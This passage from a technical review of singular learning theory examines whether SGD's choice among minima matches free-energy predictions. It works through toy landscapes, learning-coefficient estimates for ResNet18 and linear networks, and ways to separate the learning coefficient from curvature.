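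Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the theory on six pretrained networks. They trained three small language models for another 1,000 steps on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. For three image classifiers, they trained a new output layer with Adam and then continued with 2,000 steps of SGD. The walk dimensions in the table follow from their values of λ and d_s.

| Model | LLC estimate | Spectral dimension d_s | Walk dimension 2λ/d_s |
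|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 3.0 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 3.2 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 253 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 237 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 2,281 |

The power law fitted the movement of the weights closely, with an r² of 0.98 for the language models and nearly 1 for the image classifiers. The close fit means little for the classifiers because their weights had almost stopped moving. With a walk dimension of 253, distance grows by only about 3 percent between the first step and the 2,000th.

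The good fits don't show that λ controls the movement. The researchers never measured the explored volume that defines d_s. They fitted a straight line to log distance against log time and multiplied its slope by 2λ to get d_s. Doubling every LLC estimate in the table would therefore double every d_s without changing the walk dimensions or the quality of the fits. The check that d_s doesn't exceed λ has the same weakness, because it is equivalent to checking that the slope is at most ½, which means only that the weights move no faster than a random walk. Gradient noise that fades as the loss falls would also slow them down.

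One result doesn't depend on the fitted dimension. In fully connected networks trained with SGD on handwritten digits, using large batches and low learning rates, the average LLC estimate was strongly correlated with the total distance the weights had moved. Networks trained with Adam showed no strong correlation. The SGD result suggests some connection between λ and movement, but it doesn't show that degeneracy slows SGD down, because both quantities may change simply as a network learns more.

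### The moons experiment

The most direct comparison with a posterior uses a dataset of 512 points that form two interlocking half-moons. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to tell the moons apart, from 500 random starting points. Each run made 200 passes through the data in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.01. They discarded runs that hadn't converged, approximated the posterior with SGLD, and sorted the solutions from both methods into clusters.

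SGD favored one cluster more than the posterior did. After the researchers corrected for tempering, with ξ = 0.5, each cluster had almost exactly the same share under SGD as under the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions was 0.009, where zero means they are identical.

However, the researchers chose ξ by comparing the theory's predictions with the observed distribution of SGD solutions at several values of ξ. The close match therefore shows that the theory fits for some value of ξ, not that it predicted the shares. With few clusters, adjusting a single number can produce much of such a match.

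The two sets of solutions also weren't independent. SGLD started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC estimates, on the grounds that a posterior concentrates there. The comparison therefore can't reveal parts of the posterior far from anything SGD found, and it biases the sample that stands for the posterior toward low λ. A stricter test would choose ξ on one dataset, start the sampler independently of SGD, and predict cluster shares on another dataset.

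## Where gradient noise and free energy favor different parameters

Gradient noise and free energy mostly favor the same parameters, so cluster shares on a single dataset cannot separate their effects. Cases where they should favor different parameters are more informative. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a 2026 paper, describes the free energy theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to SGD. Small models are also where one can calculate and compare the two preferences.

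### Two thresholds for leaving out a weak mode

In the linear teacher-student model of Chen and colleagues, SGD never learns a mode whose strength s is below ηζ²/2, where ζ is the amplitude of the gradient noise. Free energy can also favor leaving out a mode, but only at a limited cost in loss. Suppose the errors in the targets have unit variance. A student that gives the mode strength ŝ instead of s has an extra loss of ½(ŝ − s)², so leaving the mode out costs s²/2. If this lowers the learning coefficient by Δλ, free energy favors it only while

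ns²/2 < Δλ log n, or s < √(2Δλ log n / n).

The calculation treats the student without the mode as a separate model. In the full model, the point where the mode's strength is zero is a saddle point, and the definition of λ there is unsettled.

The table compares the thresholds for Δλ = 1, η = 0.1 and ζ = 1. The last column gives the learning rate at which SGD would have the same threshold as free energy.

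| Training examples n | Free energy threshold | SGD threshold | Learning rate for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.05 | 0.0036 |

The thresholds cross at about 7,100 examples. With fewer, free energy favors leaving out some modes that SGD learns. With more, SGD leaves out modes that free energy favors learning, and the conflict soon becomes large. At n = 100,000, omitting a mode of strength 0.05 raises the free energy by 125 through the loss and lowers it by only 11.5 through λ, so the posterior odds against omitting it are about 10⁴⁹ to 1.

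The crossing point depends heavily on Δλ. For example, a linear student with 64 inputs and 64 outputs could have a hidden layer of width 8 or 9. Its matrices of rank r have r(128 − r) degrees of freedom, and λ is half that number when the width equals the rank. The ninth mode therefore raises λ by 55.5, and the thresholds cross at about 590,000 examples instead of 7,100. On a dataset of ordinary size, SGD in such a network may leave out fewer modes than minimizing free energy would.

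Shrinking the learning rate as the dataset grows could keep the thresholds equal, but η/B would have to fall like √(log n / n). Under isotropic noise, matching the posterior's temperature requires η/B to fall like 1/n, so one schedule cannot do both.

The running example's model can also collapse to a point where the loss is above its minimum. In their 2021 paper on convergence to local maxima, Ziyin and colleagues trained the model xy² on a single input whose target was −1 or 2 with equal probability. The best output is 0.5, with an average squared error of 2.25. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached this output. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to the origin, where the error is 2.5.

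With half the squared error as the loss, the gap is 0.125, which adds 125 to the free energy at 1,000 examples. In a model with two parameters, λ at a minimum cannot exceed 1, so a difference in λ could lower the free energy by at most log 1,000, or about 7, which means the origin would never have the lower free energy here.

### What a lower learning rate can undo

Lowering the learning rate lets some of the suppressed modes grow again, and how many return depends on the whole schedule. Adding up the average change in log w² for a weak mode, η(2s − ηζ²) per step, shows that a typical run ends with a larger weight w than it started with only if

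s > (ζ²/2) × (sum of η² over all steps) / (sum of η over all steps).

For the earlier schedule of 10,000 steps at 0.1 and 50,000 at 0.01, with ζ = 1, the effective threshold is 0.035, well above the 0.005 for a constant rate of 0.01. It would take 350,000 steps at the lower rate for the effective threshold to fall to 0.015, the free energy threshold for 100,000 examples. If training continued beyond that, SGD would begin to learn modes that free energy favors leaving out. Which modes SGD learns therefore depends on the length of training, which does not appear in the free energy.

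A schedule designed for weak modes does much better. A mode grows fastest at η = s/ζ², where w² typically increases by a factor of e every ζ²/s² steps. For a mode at the free energy threshold, this takes ζ²n/(2Δλ log n) steps, or about 4,300 for n = 100,000 and ζ = Δλ = 1. Since this number grows slightly more slowly than n, a roughly constant number of passes through the data could be enough. So SGD can learn the modes that free energy favors, but only if someone sets the learning rate according to n.

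Ziyin and colleagues find the same steep dependence on signal strength near a local maximum. In their example, the curvature on a batch is either 1 or slightly below −1, with equal probability, and they look for the learning rate up to 1 at which SGD escapes fastest. At that rate, a typical run takes about 2,000 steps to increase its distance from the maximum tenfold if the negative curvature is −1.1, and about 186,000 if it is −1.01. Escape therefore takes about ninety times as long when the average curvature is ten times weaker. They conclude that for some losses SGD escapes arbitrarily slowly even at the best learning rate.

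### Four toy landscapes

SGD can also fail to reach a more degenerate point even when moving there would not increase the loss. The table lists the four losses from *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* with their learning coefficients.

| Loss | λ at the less and more degenerate minima | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | nearly all of 10,000 runs end near w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | no run crosses from −w₀ to w₀ |
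| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | 1,000 runs drift toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/4 at the origin | 1,000 runs stay spread along the line |

The post computes λ for a product of even powers without a factor of one half, so its values are twice those in the table, but the ranking is the same. In the fourth landscape, only the multiplicity rises at the origin.

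#### Escape from the quadratic minimum

The first outcome seems to match the free-energy prediction, since runs left the minimum with the higher λ, but only about a third of the runs had to cross the barrier between the minima to reach the more degenerate one. Corlouer and Macé drew starting points uniformly between −w₀ and w₀, with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. The barrier is at −w₀/3, so about two thirds of the runs started on the side of the more degenerate minimum.

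According to the post, a rare batch pushes a run far up the side of the valley, where the large gradient carries it across. The share of runs left in the quadratic valley decayed exponentially, as this explanation predicts. But the quadratic minimum is unstable at these settings even without noise, and instability can produce the same decay.

The reported thresholds for escape support the second explanation. Runs escaped when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. If the loss is exactly as in the table, the curvature at −w₀ is 2(2w₀)⁴. If the settings were also varied one at a time around the values above, noiseless gradient descent becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.0060 or at w₀ = 1.58. With batches of 20, the curvature h varies from batch to batch, and instability requires the average of log|1 − ηh| to be positive, which raises these values to about 0.0067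 and 1.63.

The effect of w₀ is also hard to explain as barrier crossing. Raising w₀ from 1.6 to 1.8 doubles the barrier height, from about 24 to 48, but makes escape easier. Corlouer and Macé note that sharpness mattered more than barrier height.

Instability limits which minima SGD can find, so work co-written by Maximilian Engel characterizes which global minima are stable under SGD. In this landscape, the unstable minimum happens to have the higher λ. Multiplying the loss by a small constant would make that minimum stable without changing the λ of either minimum.

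#### No escape from the quartic minimum

In the second landscape, SGD and free energy do disagree. Runs stayed near −w₀, even with momentum, although λ is lower at w₀.

The posterior's preference for the more degenerate minimum is weak, however. For w₀ = 1 and a flat prior, the posterior weight near w₀ is about 1.7n^(1/12) times the weight near −w₀, where n is the number of examples. At 5,000 examples, the less degenerate minimum, −w₀, has about 22 percent of the weight, and its share would fall to 1 percent only at about 10²¹ examples. If SGD starts at a uniformly random point between the minima and never crosses the barrier, 40 percent of runs end at −w₀, regardless of the number of examples.

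Isotropic noise would not cross the barrier in any realistic time either. Using half of the listed loss, as for Gaussian errors of unit variance, the barrier is 0.61 high, so at T = 1/5,000 the crossing time contains a factor of about e³⁰⁰⁰. A Langevin process would stay on its original side, as SGD does, even though its long-run distribution is the posterior. This experiment therefore shows a limit of local search in general and gives little evidence about the shape of SGD's noise.

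#### Motion along a line of minima

The other two landscapes are a better test because they have no barrier. For the third, Corlouer and Macé conjecture that SGD and the posterior both concentrate at the origin in the limit of infinite time.

The table compares the posterior with SGD after a finite time, using the calculated share of posterior weight or of SGD runs with |w₂| > 0.5. The posterior uses a flat prior on the square from −1 to 1 and unit-variance errors. The SGD runs start uniformly on the line between −1 and 1 and use η = 0.01, batches of 20 and the drift law for label noise.

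| Loss | Posterior, n = 5,000 | Posterior, n = 5 billion | SGD after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 17% | 1.5% | 49% |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 36% | 19% | 50% |

In the fourth landscape, the posterior favors the origin only logarithmically. Even with a million times as much data, nearly a fifth of its weight is still on the outer half of the line. SGD does not favor the origin at all.

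The third landscape has a true difference in λ, and SGD moves in the right direction, but after 5,000 steps it is further from the posterior than in the fourth. A typical run starting at a distance of 1 would only get to about 0.91 in those 5,000 steps, and would need about 2.5 million to reach 0.1. Runs that start further out move faster under the cubic drift law. The qualitative agreement with free energy that the post describes therefore holds for the direction of SGD's movement but not for its speed.

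Adding isotropic noise would let the runs in the fourth landscape move along the line, where Larsson's analysis predicts a pull toward the origin. But with s = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a random step is typically 0.001 long, so moving a distance of 1 would take on the order of a million steps. A run of 5,000 steps would hardly show the effect.

### SGD at sharp minima

A third kind of conflict would arise if SGD settled in sharp minima while flatter ones were available. Ziyin and colleagues construct such a case with two parameters. The average loss is

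L = −w₁² − (1 + a)w₂² + w₁⁴ + 6w₁²w₂² + w₂⁴,

with a constant a > 0. There are two minima on the axis w₂ = 0 and two sharper ones on the axis w₁ = 0. The loss on a single example has an additional term ½xbw₁², where x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and b sets the strength of the noise.

The noise moves only w₁, and it vanishes on the axis with the sharper minima. Ziyin and colleagues prove that for learning rates up to about 0.17, b can be chosen so that SGD, if it converges in probability, converges to the sharper minima. All 2,000 simulated runs at a learning rate of 0.05 converged to the sharper minima, including those that started near a flatter minimum.

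But free energy favors the sharper minima too. For a = 1, the values are as follows.

| Minima | Curvatures | Hessian trace | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = ±0.71, w₂ = 0 | 4 and 2 | 6 | −0.25 | 1 |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = ±1 | 10 and 8 | 18 | −1 | 1 |

All four minima are nondegenerate, so they have the same λ, and the sharper ones have much lower loss. If L is the average negative log-probability, their lower loss outweighs their smaller width once there are at least two training examples. The construction therefore contradicts the claim that SGD always favors flat minima, but it doesn't contradict the free energy ranking.

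The noise is also very unusual. The proof sets b = 1/η − 6, so the noise gets stronger as the learning rate falls, whereas a lower learning rate normally weakens the effect of noise. At η = 0.05, b is 14, and a single step from a flatter minimum changes w₁ from 0.71 to either 0.21 or 1.20, so no run could stay at such a minimum. The value 1.20 is also outside the range |w₁| ≤ 1 that the proof assumes. Ziyin and colleagues describe all their constructions as toy examples far from practice.

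Moving the noise from w₁ to w₂ would produce a real conflict with free energy. For a = 1, η = 0.05 and b = 14, a step near one of the flatter minima would multiply w₂ by either 0.2 or 1.6. The product of these factors is 0.32, which is less than 1, so the axis w₂ = 0 would attract SGD there. The noise would also drive runs away from the sharper minima. SGD could then settle at a loss of −0.25 even though a loss of −1 is possible. Which minima attract SGD in this landscape depends on where the noise vanishes, not on sharpness or λ.

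*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* shows that SGD can reach sharp solutions under a less artificial kind of noise, in deep linear networks with several outputs and different amounts of label noise on each. In a two-layer network that learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, SGD selects the solution with the smallest Hessian trace when the noise is equally strong on both outputs. If the noise on one output has ten times the standard deviation of that on the other, the paper's formula gives a trace 2.3 times the minimum. For a hundredfold difference, the trace is 18 times the minimum.

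Uneven label noise is closer to real training, where some outputs are much more predictable than others. The paper suggests that language models face this imbalance, because common function words are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. In experiments with fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. The effect leveled off for very uneven noise, which the paper attributes to limited training time. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, so gradient noise caused it. The theory covers only small learning rates and describes where SGD ends up, not how it gets there.

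*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* likewise finds that SGD leads to sharper solutions on some datasets and flatter ones on others. Noise has a large effect on sharpness in these models, but the direction of the effect depends on the data. The paper's conclusion that there is no causal relationship between SGD and sharpness is therefore too strong if it means that noise has no effect on sharpness.

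Free energy is nearly the same for all these solutions. In the copying example, the product of the two weight matrices must equal the identity, which imposes four independent conditions on the weights. Every solution therefore has λ = 2 and m = 1, however sharp it is. Changing which output is noisier changes the solution SGD selects but does not change λ at any solution.

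## Learning coefficients measured at the end of SGD training

Researchers can find λ with a short calculation in the toy models of the previous section, but they usually have to estimate it for a network trained on real images or text. In the main experiment that did this, training settings that strengthen gradient noise lowered the estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC). But a drop in curvature also lowers the estimate, even if λ stays the same.

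### How the estimator works

The estimator of Lau and colleagues relies on the earlier formula λT for the mean excess loss of a Gibbs distribution at a low temperature T. Starting from trained parameters θ*, one draws samples from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

The inverse temperature β sets T = 1/(nβ), and the restoring force γ keeps the samples near θ*. The estimate is

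nβ × (mean loss of the samples − loss at θ*).

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 4,621 and T about 0.0002 for 50,000 training examples. Watanabe proved that with this β, the bias of the estimate vanishes as n grows, provided that the samples cover a fixed neighborhood of θ* that contains no minimizer more degenerate than θ*. Lau and colleagues replace that neighborhood with the restoring force. They conjecture that the estimate still tends to λ under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave to future work.

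The running example shows why γ matters. At the point (0, 1), λ is 1/2. With n = 50,000 and γ = 1, a sampler that runs long enough drifts along the line x = 0 to the more degenerate origin, and the estimate is 0.24. With γ = 100, the samples stay near (0, 1), and the estimate is 0.49. But a strong restoring force also hides small curvatures, so no single γ suits every network.

The samples come from SGLD. With step size a, each step changes θ by

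−(a/2) [ nβ × (batch gradient) + γ(θ − θ*) ] + noise of variance a in each direction.

Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding all earlier samples. Stopping too early makes the estimate too low.

### Accuracy on linear networks

Deep linear networks are the largest models for which the learning coefficient λ is known exactly. Lau and colleagues estimated λ for randomly generated deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, using nearly 100 networks for most sizes and 54 for the largest. Their estimates were close to the values given by a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. The estimates remained accurate when they were made at parameters reached by SGD training.

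Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all exact fits, which may be lower than λ at the point tested. Suppose the product of two 2 × 2 matrices should be zero. Then λ is 2 where one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, and 3/2 where both have rank one. A correct estimate of 2 at the first kind of point would look a third too high compared with the formula.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by calculating λ at each point they tested. They found that plain SGLD was accurate at typical exact fits but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Such a bias would exaggerate any real move by SGD toward degenerate points. In networks with about 10 million parameters, plain SGLD could be accurate on average at the most degenerate points, but only at step sizes where many runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which scales each parameter's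 step by the size of its recent gradients, worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by λ, but it tended to overestimate λ at typical points.

No existing theorem guarantees that these samplers converge for such networks. As Hitchcock and Hoogland explain, the standard results require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for three layers the gradient grows as the fifth power of distance.

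Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead off the zero-loss set, but in general λ can be lower. On the line y = 0 of the running example, one direction leads off the set, but λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues calculate exact values for two-variable polynomials, which could provide test cases for this kind of degeneracy.

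### The ResNet18 experiment

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum, one at a time.

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

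Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC estimate and raised test accuracy. Most runs reached nearly zero training loss, so the loss could not distinguish them. Repeating the learning rate and batch size experiments with momentum gave similar results. A stronger penalty on the squared length of the weights also lowered the estimate.

Every configuration was run with five random seeds. The estimates used a = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1, batches of 2,048 and chains of 3,000 steps, or 2,500 in the batch-size experiment, with the loss averaged over the last tenth of each chain. The sampler settings were chosen once for each set of experiments to keep the estimates comparable. A few negative or divergent estimates were removed by hand.

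The true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, so the researchers could not calibrate the estimates, and they interpret only the differences between runs. The experiment doesn't show how the three settings interact.

### How falling curvature lowers the estimate

Take a direction of curvature h at a quadratic minimum. The sampling density is Gaussian in that direction, with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The loss therefore rises by an average of ½h/(nβh + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

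½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

Any direction with h > 0 adds exactly ½ to λ, but it adds close to ½ to the estimate only if h is much larger than the cutoff c = γ/(nβ). For n = 50,000 and γ = 1, c is about 0.0002, so a direction with h = 0.0001 adds 0.16 to the estimate. The contributions from all directions sum to half the soft rank of the Hessian with cutoff c.

This formula assumes that the sampler has reached equilibrium. In the ResNet18 experiment, many directions would not have had time to do so. After t steps, noise alone can give a direction a variance of at most about at, which is 0.0006 after 3,000 steps. Under γ = 1, an exactly flat direction has an equilibrium variance of 1 and needs about 5 million steps to approach it. For a chain that starts at θ*, the contribution after t steps is

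½ · nβh / (nβh + γ) · [1 − exp(−at(nβh + γ))].

The table compares a chain in equilibrium with the last tenth of a 3,000-step chain at the experiment's settings.

| Curvature h | Contribution to λ | To the estimate, in equilibrium | To the estimate, 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.00013 |

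The short chain raises the curvature cutoff from about 0.0002 to about 0.4. A direction with curvature well below 0.4 contributes about 1.3 times its curvature to the estimate, so for these directions the estimate measures part of the Hessian trace. Dividing all the small curvatures by four would divide their contribution by about four but leave λ unchanged.

Waiting until the loss stops rising, as the researchers advise, doesn't remove this problem. If the loss did level off in the ResNet18 chains, directions with curvature well below 0.4 must have contributed little to the total rise. Either the network has few such directions, or they are too flat to raise the loss noticeably in 3,000 steps. In the second case, the estimate would roughly reflect the number of steep directions and leave out the rest.

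The linear networks are an easier test in this respect. Their inputs ranged from −10 to 10, and their random weights had unit variance before the researchers lowered the rank of some matrices, so most directions are either steep or exactly flat.

### Training settings that lower curvature

All three settings in the ResNet18 experiment can lower curvature without changing λ.

In ResNet18, the length of the weights before a normalization layer doesn't affect the output. The gradient is perpendicular to these weights, so without weight decay every SGD step makes them longer. The increase grows with the learning rate and the size of the batch gradient, which is larger on average for smaller batches because they contain more noise. Doubling the length of the weights would leave the network's function and λ unchanged but divide the curvature with respect to them by four. A direction with h = 0.1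 would then contribute 0.03 to the estimate instead of 0.12.

Lau and colleagues tested a similar rescaling in a small ReLU network. They multiplied one layer by a factor and divided the next by the same factor. The estimate stayed the same as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to adjust the sampler's step for each layer by hand to match the rescaling. The ResNet18 experiment used plain SGLD without this adjustment.

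Cross-entropy adds another difficulty. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the loss further, so the training loss has no minimum at finite weights. The scaling also reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. This curvature is about q when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 − q, so it falls about tenfold as q falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Runs that have scaled up their outputs further may have lower estimates only because of this smaller curvature.

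Learning rate and momentum strongly affect how far training progresses. The learning rate times the number of steps is 150 for the lowest learning rate and 6,000 for the highest, and momentum of 0.9 increases the effective learning rate about tenfold. The batch-size comparison is cleaner because all runs used the same learning rate and number of steps. The runs with the smallest batches went through the data only 32 times, compared with 2,048 for the largest, and still had lower estimates and higher accuracy. This is the experiment's best evidence that gradient noise lowers the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the noise lowered λ or only the curvature.

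Learning rate and momentum can also favor flatter solutions without noise. *Implicit Regularization in Heavy-Ball Momentum Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient descent with momentum approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss, with an added penalty on the squared length of the original loss's gradient. The penalty is proportional to the learning rate, and momentum of 0.9 makes it 190 times as strong as it would be without momentum. It is still 19 times as strong when the learning rate is lowered to keep the overall speed the same.

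They illustrate this with a two-weight model, similar to the earlier example uw, in which every exact fit has the same λ. Training with more momentum ended at exact fits with a smaller u² + w², and therefore a smaller Hessian trace.

The ResNet18 experiment parallels earlier work by Dherin and coauthors on geometric complexity, which measures how steeply a network's output varies with its input. Higher learning rates and smaller batches lower that measure too, so the pattern in the LLC estimates is not specific to λ.

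### Adam, entropy-SGD and language models

Lower LLC estimates do not always go with higher accuracy. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with many combinations of settings. The final LLC estimate averaged 3.1 for Adam and 12.5 for SGD, but mean test accuracy was 90.4 percent for Adam and 94.1 percent for SGD. The estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.8 for Adam and 11.8 for SGD.

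For SGD, the LLC estimate had little correlation with the learning rate, unlike in ResNet18. It did correlate with batch size, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute this to the estimator's sensitivity to batch size. Their sampler used chains of 400 draws and discarded no early samples, which tends to make estimates too low. These results therefore neither confirm nor rule out the ResNet18 pattern. The moons experiment used the same estimator settings, so the concentration of SGD solutions at low LLC estimates there is open to the same doubt.

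Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimize a local free energy. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits 80 times. As they expected, entropy-SGD reached solutions with lower estimates of λ than SGD did. This shows that the estimator responds to a deliberate search for wide regions. However, the estimator and entropy-SGD both depend on the loss within a finite distance of the solution, so either low curvature or low λ could explain the lower estimates.

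It is hard to tell from the available measurements how training settings affect the learning coefficients of language models. Lau and colleagues trained a small transformer with 3.4 million parameters ten times with AdamW and obtained similar estimates each time, but they did not vary the learning rate or batch size. When Hennick and De Baerdemacker repeated their language model runs with Adam instead of SGD, the estimates for each model differed by at most about 2 percent. But those runs lasted only 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which may be too little training for the choice of optimizer to matter.

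Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer throughout its training. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gave consistent curves, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return wrong values that looked plausible.

### Measurements that could separate λ from curvature

Varying β is the most direct test. Suppose one network has 100 directions of curvature 0.0001, another has 32 directions of curvature 1, and both are otherwise flat. Then λ is 50 for the first and 16 for the second. With γ = 1 and a sampler in equilibrium, the estimates of λ are as follows.

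| nβ | First network, λ = 50 | Second network, λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,621 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 50,000 | 41.7 | 16.0 |
| 500,000 | 49.0 | 16.0 |

At the usual β for 50,000 examples, the two estimates of λ are almost equal, although one true λ is three times the other. A larger β reveals the difference. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recommends computing estimates at several values of β, plotting them against 1/log(nβ), and extrapolating to zero. It also advises raising nβ before adding a restoring force of strength γ, because that force changes the distribution one is trying to sample.

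Raising β has two drawbacks. Watanabe's theorem requires β to shrink like 1/log n. At larger β, the samples increasingly reflect details of the training loss, whose λ may differ from that of the population loss. The sampler also needs more steps. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest one that should count toward λ. With curvatures of 100 and 0.0001, this ratio is a million.

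Researchers often choose β for convenience. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that values other than 1/log n are common because SGLD behaves better with them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for instance, uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01 for small transformers. Such estimates can track changes within one model, but estimates at a single β cannot distinguish a change in λ from a change in curvature.

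Another approach is to pick checkpoints from high-noise and low-noise runs that have the same Hessian trace and check whether their LLC estimates still differ. Matching the trace alone is not enough, since a few large eigenvalues can dominate it, so it would be better to match the whole distribution of curvatures. In networks with normalization layers, a simpler first step is to rescale the weights feeding each such layer to a standard norm before sampling. This removes the effect of weight norm on the estimate without changing the function or λ.

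Linear networks would allow the cleanest test. If all layers have width d and the target matrix is invertible, then every layer is invertible at any exact fit, so λ is always d²/2 (50 for d = 10). One could train such networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of label noise, and estimate λ with the sampler settings used for ResNet18. Any systematic difference between the estimates would have to come from curvature or from the sampler. With a target of lower rank, λ does vary between exact fits, and it can be calculated from the ranks of the products of successive layers by Hitchcock and Hoogland's method. One could then check directly whether noisier training ends at lower λ.

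One could also measure volume without SGLD. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of the low-loss region around a network from a small number of samples. A single volume depends on both λ and the constant c in the volume law, but repeating the measurement at smaller and smaller loss tolerances would separate them.
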